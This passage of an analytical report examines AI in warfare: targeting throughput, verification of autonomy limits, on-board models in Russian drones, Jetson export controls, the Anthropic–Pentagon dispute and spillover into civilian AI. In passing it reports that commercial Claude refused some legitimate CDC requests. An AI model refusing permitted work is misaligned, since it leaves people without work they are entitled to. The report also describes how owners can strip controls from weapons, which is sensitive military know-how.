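The faster lists may have brought military results. At 100 targets a day, the old process would have supplied at most 3,800 in 38 days, and American forces hit more than 13,000. But planners may have prepared many of those targets before the war, in which case the comparison overstates the software's effect. The language model's contribution is harder to see. Image recognition alone had already raised capacity to 1,000 targets a day, about three times what the force struck, so the language model's further fivefold increase could have helped only by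 offering better targets or finding urgent ones sooner. Steckler's doubts about the campaign's strategic results are another reason to question how much the extra capacity helped.

The official's figures count targets, not mistakes, so they cannot show whether speed raised the error rate. Even if accuracy stays the same, more strikes produce more errors. If one target in 100 is wrong, 13,000 strikes produce 130 mistakes and 3,800 produce 38.

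Spare capacity could also reduce errors, since commanders with 5,000 candidates for 340 strikes can reject all but the most certain, but only if somebody checks them. Ten people working 12-hour shifts would have 86 seconds per candidate, while 200 people would have almost half an hour. The number of reviewers therefore matters more than the speed of the software, and the official's claim does not include that number.

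Iran also made the war expensive without matching the Americans' speed, because its opponents used costly missiles against its cheap Shaheds. Iran was much weaker and may have had no other option, but its response shows that a slower army can compete on cost.

### Whether anyone could check a limit

An agreement to keep human approval needs a way to detect cheating, especially in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the scores in the table's first row are monthly and the contest lasts a year. A side that cheats gains 2 a month until its rival finds out and delegates too, after which both lose 5 a month. The cheater comes out ahead only if the cheating stays secret for almost nine months. But if it can win the war within weeks, the threat of later retaliation does little to deter it.

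Altmann and Sauer admit that the forbidden feature might be just a box that an operator ticks on a screen. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, no government will let its rivals inspect its software, and an army could restore the forbidden version minutes after an inspection.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, show how much easier it was to check physical weapons than software, which gives off nothing that an inspector can measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

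| Agreement | What it limits | How others can check | What it suggests for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missile treaty (1987) | A class of missiles | Inspection and neutron measurements | A similar check needs a physical difference |
| New START (2010, expired in February 2026) | Numbers of deployed nuclear warheads and launchers | Counting and inspection | Counting drones does not show what their software does |
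| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A whole class of weapons | No formal inspections | States can ban technology with civilian uses, but may cheat |
| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | One use of lasers | Soldiers with damaged eyes are evidence | A ban on a use can leave the technology legal |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest match, because laboratories use the same equipment for medicine and for weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway. The laser ban is a more hopeful precedent, but an autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a piloted one.

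Altmann and Sauer therefore propose checking attacks afterwards. Each weapon would keep a secure record of its sensor data and its exchanges with operators, and a state under suspicion would give the encrypted record to an international body. A one-way drone destroys its recorder, so the operator's equipment would have to keep a copy. That copy would show whether a person had marked the target before a jammer cut the link. Missing records would look suspicious, but records can be forged, and a state could follow the rule in peacetime and drop it on the first day of a war.

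Breaches of some limits would leave physical evidence. For example, a treaty could require every armed drone without a cable to carry a working receiver, and wreckage without one would reveal a breach. The rule would ban drones like the Molniyas that nobody can call back, though a receiver would not prove that a person chose the target. The diplomats in Geneva, who have until 2028 to draft a possible accord, would still have to persuade states that want such drones to accept the rule.

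Agreements on behaviour need less inspection. Horowitz suggests that states share information about deployed systems under an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Cold War agreement to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that some existing rules for such encounters cover only crewed vessels and aircraft.

Such rules could lower E by making autonomous weapons less likely to start a war by accident. That is good in itself, but it also makes the weapons more attractive. In the table, an army does not follow a rival that delegates when E is 10, but it does when E is 2.

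### Telling a compulsion from a belief in one

In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Armies can also be too slow to adopt a faster weapon. During the American Civil War, Union generals distrusted breech-loading rifles and kept most soldiers on slower muzzle-loaders. Horowitz says this probably hurt their army's performance.

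Forecasts about AI can encourage the first kind of mistake. A 2020 RAND commentary argues that exaggerated predictions, such as Vladimir Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world, have too much influence on the debate. Governments can also confirm each other's fears. The United States cites rivals' drone production when it plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, and those rivals can cite the command when they plan their own.

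An army could measure G and L in exercises without live warheads. Two forces with the same drones and jamming would fight under all four combinations of approval and delegation. A side that keeps approval would get the best alternatives to delegating, including terminal guidance, enough people to share the approvals and limits set before launch. If it still lost to a delegating enemy far more often than when it delegated, even after several months to adapt, the enemy's speed would be forcing it to delegate. If terminal guidance closed most of that gap, or the gap was just as large against an enemy that kept approval, the enemy's speed would not be the reason to delegate.

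Such exercises would need many runs. To distinguish a force that wins 70 per cent of its battles from one that wins half, testers need about 90 battles with each. Tabletop games are cheaper but cannot replace them. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues changed the rules and engagement statistics of a commercial game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. Players can learn from such a game how to use a weapon, but it cannot test how often the weapon hits, because the designers set those odds.

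E is harder to measure because neither side will share its software with the other. An army could run its own software against several simulated opponents, insert false alarms and count how often shooting starts. If small changes to the opponent's program produced very different counts, the army would learn that it cannot predict how often shooting would start against a real opponent's software.

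## AI models on board and the loss of remote control

A drone that has to work through jamming carries its AI model on board, so an army that captures the drone can sometimes obtain its enemy's software. Running a model on the device itself instead of on a remote server is called edge deployment. It also puts the model beyond its supplier's reach.

### What the supplier can no longer do

When someone uses a chatbot, each request usually travels to the supplier's servers. The supplier can record the request, refuse it or close the account, and one new version of the model corrects a mistake for every user. A model on a device runs without the supplier's help. How much control the supplier loses depends on whether the device ever connects to it:

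| What the supplier can do | Model on the supplier's server | Device that sometimes connects | Device that never connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Yes | Only if the device sends back records | No |
| Refuse a request | Yes | Only through rules built in beforehand | Only through rules built in beforehand |
| Correct a mistake | At once, for everyone | At the next connection | Only in units not yet delivered |
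| Withdraw access | At once | At the next connection, if the software checks | Only if the permission expires by itself |
| Keep the model secret | Yes, unless someone breaks in | Only as well as the device protects it | Only as well as the device protects it |

A device that connects regularly can be almost as easy to correct as a server. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones by their sound, analyses the recordings on a shoebox-sized computer at each station. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the model, according to CSIS, and then upgrades all the stations remotely. A Molniya without a receiver has no connection in flight. Its crew can update it before launch, but the company that made its chip or model has no control over those updates.

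Some users have little reason to install corrections, because an attacker with many drones can launch another when one hits the wrong building. The Molfar Intelligence Institute writes that the number of weapons makes up for even a 25 per cent error rate, but that is true only for the attacker, not for people in the buildings hit by mistake. A supplier who wanted to fix the fault to protect them could not correct the drones already in use.

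Capturing a drone also exposes its software. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, and that encrypting the software slows the copying considerably. Without encryption, the enemy can run the captured model on thousands of pictures and see what it marks as a target. This is more useful than studying the model's internal workings, because the methods for that, according to Fujimoto and Benz, are still too immature to give evidence all experts would accept.

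### What fits on a small computer

Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile navigates by comparing the ground below it with stored images, using a 1980s-design Intel processor in a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms. Molfar says a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist computer the size of a credit card, can now handle visual navigation. Russia's Susanin module uses a computer of this class and guides the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya. Similar hardware can run terminal guidance.

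Finding and classifying targets takes more computing power, so weapons makers use Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module for robots and cameras. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives the capacity of one version as 67 trillion operations a second. A compact vision model might need 20 billion operations to find the vehicles in one image. Processing 30 images a second would then take 600 billion operations a second, less than 1 per cent of the module's nominal capacity. Real software achieves only part of that capacity, but it would still be more than enough.

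CSIS found that a second reason Ukrainian companies prefer small models is that they can retrain them quickly on small sets of images. Engineers who analysed drone footage for Ukraine's defence ministry got better accuracy from several specialised models than from one general model.

Language models are harder to fit because they need much more memory. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes. The computer has to read almost all of the parameters to produce each word or part of a word. The larger version of the Jetson Orin NX reads about 100 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 25 words or parts of words a second. A 200-word description of a scene would take at least 8 seconds, during which a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 220 metres. A model with 70 billion parameters would need 35 gigabytes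 and would not fit in the computer's memory.

However, larger models are reaching robots. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which went on sale in 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory, and that year Google released a model that runs on a robot and turns spoken instructions into movements. The Thor's developer kit cost about $3,500, seven times the price of a $500 attack drone, so it makes more sense for a large reusable aircraft. Armies can also run a big model on the ground to plan a mission and load only the plan onto the drone. Published accounts of Russian wreckage mention cameras, terrain pictures and object recognition, but no language models.

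### Inside the V2U and the MS001

Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published its findings on the V2U in June 2025, when Russian forces were using the drone on the Sumy front. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) identifies its computer as a Chinese Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin. Most other parts, including the engine and the rangefinder, were also Chinese, but the light sensor came from Sony in Japan. The agency named two Russian and two Chinese companies that supplied or assembled the parts.

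The V2U also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, which let a pilot fly it over the phone network. If the mobile operator identified the card, it could block it, but Nvidia has no comparable way to switch off the drone's Jetson.

The second drone, the MS001, was an upgraded Shahed that Ukrainian forces shot down in the Sumy region the same month. Its name is a number on the aircraft (Litnarovych, *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*). Investigators found a Jetson Orin computer, an infrared camera and an Iranian satellite-navigation system that resists jamming. The computer could select targets automatically by comparing the camera's picture with stored models, and the drone could strike predefined targets, according to Khrystoforov (2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). The drone could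 also transmit video and exchange commands by radio.

The MS001's jam-resistant satellite receiver suggests that the drone does use coordinates, although the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov called it a "digital predator" that "doesn't carry coordinates, it thinks". The agency claimed only that the drone could recognise and strike predefined targets. That month, the Institute for the Study of War published an assessment titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

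As with the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, the parts in these weapons are not enough to establish what they can do. The agency inferred that the V2U navigates by camera partly because it has only one GPS module, and TechRadar says nobody has independently confirmed its classification as an AI weapon. Sources also disagree about the Lancet. The Institute for Science and International Security says its Jetson lets the drone seek and track objects autonomously, but ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) says that an operator still guides it in real time and that Russia is trying to add autonomous targeting.

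### Export controls and chips that anyone can buy

Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, but its modules kept arriving, according to Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, a lawyer's newsletter. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile, and said that this "may indicate" the use of AI, according to Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*. The chip is dated March 2025 according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, and October 2025 according to Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. Either way, it was made at least three years after direct sales stopped.

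Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups, that it is not available in Russia, and that the company "cannot track products after they are sold". American law bars exports to Russia for military use. But the strict controls on Nvidia's data-centre chips do not cover the Jetson, so shops in most other countries can sell it legally. The illegal step comes later, perhaps when a reseller that Nvidia has never dealt with sends it to Russia.

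Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* cites a New York Times finding that the circuit board under the Jetson in a Russian drone was stamped "Made in China". The stamp shows where the board was made but not how it reached Russia, because Chinese board makers sell abroad.

The tracking that Nvidia and Congress propose would not solve this problem. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use software that reports where their chips are. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make chipmakers track advanced AI processors (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). A data-centre chip stays in one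 building with a permanent network connection, whereas a Jetson may end up in a farm robot or a drone that never goes online. Nvidia therefore has the same problem with civilian buyers as with weapons makers, and it may be unable to tell them apart from its records.

Smugglers evade even the data-centre controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026).

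EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reports that American officials are considering separate export controls on the Jetson but haven't decided which models to cover. The article names no officials, so this is thin evidence. It adds that Chinese alternatives may perform worse and that switching to them would mean adapting and retesting software.

Controls would probably hurt cheap drones most. A German shop sells the Orin NX for €685, about twice the price of a basic Molniya, so a further rise could make on-board targeting too expensive for a drone that Russia launches by the thousand. The same rise would add little to the price of a cruise missile. Russia could also keep visual navigation and terminal guidance by running them on weaker boards. Stricter rules could affect Ukraine's suppliers too, because the Vector, a German reconnaissance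 drone with more than 500 systems in Ukraine, also uses a Jetson Orin.

### Modules for any weapon and models for anyone

Ukrainian companies sell guidance modules as separate parts, usually smaller than a bar of soap. CSIS describes modules that combine a chip, its software and sometimes a camera, and fit small drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground robots. The seller may not know which weapon a module will be used on. A module tested on a slow rotor drone could behave differently on a fast fixed-wing one, where each object stays in view for less time.

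The software can come from people who have no connection with weapons. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on openly released vision models. Anyone can download such a model, retrain it on pictures of tanks, and copy the result onto as many drones as they like. The publisher can forbid military use in the licence or take the file down, but neither affects copies people already have. Keeping military pictures out of the original training data would do little to prevent this, because engineers can add their own from combat footage or social media.

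A supplier can train a chatbot to refuse some requests, but a vision model only draws a box around a truck and labels it "truck", whether it runs on a traffic camera or a bomb. Nothing in the image shows what the user will do with the label.

### Locks, permissions and logs

Engineers can build some controls into the device itself. Each control stops some people, but the owner usually has the weapon, the tools and the time to remove that control.

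| Remedy | Who could require it | What it stops | What an unwilling owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed software | The army, the weapon maker or the chipmaker | A crew or thief who loads altered software | Replace the computer |
| Locked hardware | The army or the weapon maker | A captor who wants to copy the model | Load a different model on another board |
| Expiring permission | The supplier or an exporting government | Use long after the supplier withdraws consent | Replace the software that checks the date |
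| Limits and logs on board | The army, or states through a treaty | Careless use, and disputes over what happened | Change the limits or erase the log |

A device that requires signed software runs a program only after checking that the maker signed it with a secret key. On a Jetson, the company that builds the finished product sets the key, and a new module accepts any program. To keep weapons makers out, Nvidia would have to hold the keys itself and approve every program that a student or robotics startup wrote. The customers it says it makes the module for would then probably go elsewhere.

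Locked hardware encrypts the model and can erase the key if someone opens the case. A weapon that flies without a link must carry that key, so a skilled captor with enough time may still extract it. Even a short delay in extracting the key can be enough protection, though, if the maker replaces the model every few weeks.

Expiring permissions come closest to restoring the supplier's power to withdraw access, and they work under jamming because a crew can renew them before launch. Their effect depends on how long they last and how quickly an army uses its drones. Suppose an army has ten days' stock, launches the drones at a steady rate, and loses its supplier's consent today, with the permissions' expiry dates evenly spread. If permissions last 30 days, only about one drone in six loses its permission before launch. If they last seven days, about two in three do. Shorter permissions give the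 supplier more power, but an interrupted renewal could then ground an army's drones in the middle of a battle, a risk few armies would accept from a foreign company.

Limits and logs help an army that wants to control its own crews. But anyone with access to the software can change them, so a treaty that required them would face the inspection problem that Altmann and Sauer describe.

A supplier of one-way drones can also exert control by stopping deliveries, because the army needs more drones every week. An army with ten days' stock would then have ten days to find another source. This threat is strong if one company makes the whole weapon, but not if the buyer can order the computer from a shop and download the model for free.

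## Does military demand change how civilian AI is designed?

An army that can buy its computers from a shop and download its models for free has little need to bargain with the companies that made them. But only a few companies can build the largest AI models, and most of those companies' customers are civilians. If the companies change their products to suit armed forces, the arguments about jamming and speed could affect people far from any war. Spillover here means military requirements changing how civilian AI systems are designed, sold or restricted.

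A company can change the rules for using a model without changing the model. A usage rule is a customer's promise, such as not to put the software in a weapon. Design covers which requests the model refuses, whether it asks before acting, and whether anyone monitors it. Military demand could affect usage rules or design in five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Channel | What would be visible if it operated |
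|---|---|
| Money | Military sales make up a large share of revenue, or companies drop civilian products to win them |
| Contract terms | Clauses written for the armed forces turn up in civilian contracts, or companies retrain civilian models to comply |
| Shared techniques | Methods invented for weapons appear in civilian products |
| Shared suppliers | Civilian buyers face new prices or restrictions because armies buy from the same company |
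| Weaker norms of human approval | Civilian products stop asking for approval, and their makers cite military practice |

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not "lethal autonomous warfare" or the mass surveillance of Americans.

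Most of what is known about the dispute over those two limits comes from a lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized it in her March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic says Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon says that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

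Lin's later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), sets out the uncontested facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials, in his AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to the Pentagon that the company had based the limits on how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

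Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries understandable, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin counted these threats as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

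Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any with Anthropic. He signed Anthropic's formal designation as a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, e-mailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "we are very close here".

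The Pentagon's best argument is about who controls an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to phone them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Taken literally, that would be useless to a ship's crew with eight seconds to fire. But Lin found no sign that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. The company cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms, so the Pentagon could have broken the limit on autonomous weapons without the company finding out.

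The argument about sabotage is weaker. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. Lin found that once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the model does not change and Anthropic can neither access it nor shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

### What the other companies accepted

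OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work hours after Hegseth's order. The agreement allows all lawful purposes but bars the Pentagon from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said that the models would run only on remote servers, not on devices such as drones, and that its own safety software and staff would be involved. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

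The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause in OpenAI's contract doesn't either. The clause depends on rules that the Pentagon writes and that Trump ordered it to revise. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so loosening the directive later would not change the contract, but no court has tested that reading.

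According to press reports, xAI agreed to "all lawful use" in classified systems a few days before the February deadline. Google reportedly signed an agreement in April allowing "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly includes a statement that Google's system is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto the government's decisions.

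| Company | Terms on autonomous weapons | Who decides whether a use is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned | The company, through its contract |
| OpenAI | Allowed where law and policy do not require human control | The government's rules, fixed at signing according to OpenAI |
| Google (as reported) | "Not intended" without appropriate human oversight | The government |
| xAI (as reported) | Allowed if lawful | The government |

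Companies had been loosening their rules for years before the Pentagon demanded it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy. In February 2025 Google deleted its 2018 pledge, and two senior executives cited the global competition for leadership in AI in a post.

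Google's deletion came five months before the $200 million awards and almost a year before Hegseth's order, so neither can have caused it. Google may have expected military sales, or its leaders may have come to think that democracies need the technology. The deletion changed what Google would agree to sell, but no evidence links it to a change in what Google's civilian models do. Many of the people who build these models still seem to want limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

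### Two courts, two laws

The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case, finding that the government had punished the company for its speech. She cancelled the designation at issue there and Hegseth's order that contractors stop dealing with Anthropic. The government's appeal against her earlier injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

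On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which is based on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

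The two courts had much the same facts about the technology and drew opposite conclusions. Lin looked at the installed model, which Anthropic cannot alter. Katsas said in May that this hardly mattered, because the Pentagon would need a new and very different model three months later. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the Washington court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. Lin's answer is that an update means a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

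On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court does not appear to have decided by 4 December, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude but cannot order its contractors to cut all ties with the company.

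### What the Pentagon's money can buy

Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In May 2026 the company put its run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at over $47 billion, so the agreement could supply at most about 0.2 per cent of its revenue. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November, while the Pentagon's designation was in force. That is about 400 times the agreement's maximum value.

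A customer that small can't dictate how a company designs its main product, and Anthropic did give up the contract. The government has much more power when it can stop other customers from buying. According to Adevărul, Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic is in a lawsuit and has reason to choose a high figure, but even $2 billion would be 20 times what the agreement could have paid in a year. Other suppliers can see that refusing a contract term may cost them far more than the contract is worth.

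Military spending on AI could also grow. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, more than Anthropic's annual revenue run rate in May. If a tenth of the request went to one supplier of AI models, it would equal about 12 per cent of Anthropic's run rate, enough to influence a company's plans. However, Congress has not approved the money, and the request is mainly for drones.

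Military demand can influence small companies more easily than large ones. Skydio, the American drone maker whose older model suffered from Russian jamming, stopped selling drones to consumers in 2023 to concentrate on businesses and governments, including armed forces. Military demand was not the only reason, since cheap Chinese drones had made the consumer market difficult. Still, Skydio dropped a civilian product while developing a drone that resists jamming, as we would expect if military money influences what companies build.

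### Separate versions for the military

If military demand changed the design of civilian AI, the ordinary version of a model should become more like the military one. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national-security customers. Lin's ruling describes how it differs from the commercial version:

- Both go through training meant to make the model follow human values and intentions.
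- The commercial version runs with software that detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes step in. On Claude Gov, such software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.
- Ordinary customers accept a longer list of forbidden uses.

Military demand did change design here, but in a separate product. Adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch, so a company has little reason to loosen the limits on the version that millions of civilians use to please one buyer. Anthropic's rivals also seem to be making separate military versions. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was moving its classified work off Claude in September and had begun to use "military-tuned" models. The move was taking longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had set in March, which suggests that even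 a determined buyer can't replace such a model quickly.

One episode shows how pressure on design might still arise. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem for that agency, and Lin saw nothing malicious or even careless in the episode. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the Washington court gave the model's refusals as one reason for upholding the designation. If a refusal can help get a supplier excluded, every company that sells to the government has a legal reason to train its models to refuse less.

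Military contract terms could also spread to civilian agencies. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for those agencies, drafted a clause that would allow any lawful government use of an AI system and bar the system from refusing work because of its supplier's policies. If adopted, this clause, which began in the military, would apply to AI used in tax offices and veterans' hospitals. Suppliers might still comply by offering a separate government version, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon, and leave their public version unchanged.

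### What drones take from civilian technology

Most of the techniques and parts in today's drones, such as Jetson computers and open vision models, came from civilian companies, which paid to develop them before armies adapted them. Some technology also moves from military to civilian use. Navigation by camera, for example, would help a civilian drone that loses its satellite signal, but engineers had worked on that for robots and cars before the war.

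Anthropic's limits also matter little to these weapons, because drones carry small vision models. Frontier models, which are among the largest and most capable, run on remote servers, and jamming cuts a drone off from those servers as well as from its pilot. Claude therefore could not steer a jammed drone, so even if jamming forces armies to let drones choose their own targets, that is no reason to remove the limits on Claude.

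Speed and numbers give the Pentagon a better case for wanting frontier models. Claude helped produce target lists in the war with Iran, and a model on a server could in principle direct many drones where communication links work. Frontier models can also write software for weapons. Michael complained on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions go well beyond the two limits in Lin's undisputed facts. He may have meant the terms for ordinary customers, which would also bind a defence contractor using the commercial version of Claude, or the earlier terms, most of which Anthropic gave up.

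Military demand could affect civilian buyers through restrictions on the sale of parts. If the American government adopts the export controls it is reportedly considering for the Jetson, a farm-robot company in a third country might need a licence for a computer it can now order from a shop. Its robot would work as before but might cost more or arrive later.

Shared suppliers also give some people influence over both military and civilian AI. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to advise the Pentagon on future military technology. He named Musk, whose company sells AI to the Pentagon, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, to co-lead it. Three watchdog groups sued over the panel's secrecy, and in November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely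 Opaque'* (2026). MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, says taking part brings no advantage in government purchasing. The panel could shape what the Pentagon buys, but there is no evidence yet that it shapes the AI civilians get.

### Self-driving cars and satellite navigation

The self-driving car is the clearest modern case of a military programme starting a civilian industry. In October 2000 Congress set the armed forces a goal of having a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned and remotely controlled by 2015. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, went further and held races for vehicles that drove themselves.

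| Race | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | About 230 kilometres of the Mojave Desert | Nobody finished; the best vehicle went about 12 kilometres |
| October 2005 | 212 kilometres of desert | Five finished; Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours |
| November 2007 | About 96 kilometres of streets on a closed air base, with other traffic | Six finished; Carnegie Mellon University's car won |

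DARPA paid out $5.5 million in prizes for its self-driving races, as well as grants to some teams. In 2009 Google began its self-driving project, which became Waymo, under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. It also hired Chris Urmson, a leader of Carnegie Mellon's team. One competitor had built a rotating laser scanner for the races. Most of the 2007 finishers carried it, and it became a standard sensor for the industry.

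Civilian companies took on people, methods and a sensor from a military programme. DARPA wanted vehicles that needed no link to a driver, so its rules let nobody steer a car from outside during the race, and officials could only pause it or switch it off by radio. Waymo's cars also drive themselves, but they work in cities with good mobile networks, so remote staff can advise a car that is unsure what to do. Waymo designed its cars for the passengers, regulators and other road users it had to satisfy. The armed forces missed the goal, set by Congress, of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

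The races are therefore evidence that military funding can determine which technology appears early and who knows how to build it, but they provide little evidence that a military preference for machines without human control survives in the civilian product. They are also a hopeful case, because soldiers and commuters both wanted much the same thing, a vehicle that avoids collisions.

In the case of GPS, a military requirement did make a civilian design worse. The American military built the satellites and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate so that enemies could not use the best one. Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to about 100 metres until President Clinton ended the practice in 2000. The military could do this because it owned the whole system, which is not true of AI.

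A company can nevertheless split its customers in a similar way. Anthropic offers its cyber-security model Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud only to American public-sector teams that pass its checks, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Its motive is different, because it fears that criminals would misuse a tool that finds software weaknesses. But governments might demand such limits for military reasons if they came to see strong civilian models mainly as tools an enemy could use.

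### Human approval in civilian products

Of the ways military demand could change civilian AI, weakening the norm of human approval is the hardest to observe, because companies rarely explain why their systems stopped asking for permission. Claude and its rivals can already carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, without a person approving each step. Customers want this because approving every step is tedious, and that is enough to explain it without any military influence.

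Civilian design choices may also carry over into military use. Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, so the armed forces will receive software whose makers had office work in mind when they decided when it should stop and ask for approval. An approval step that annoys office workers may be the only check on a list of military targets. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough for them, and according to the court record, such models are riskier when they act with little supervision.

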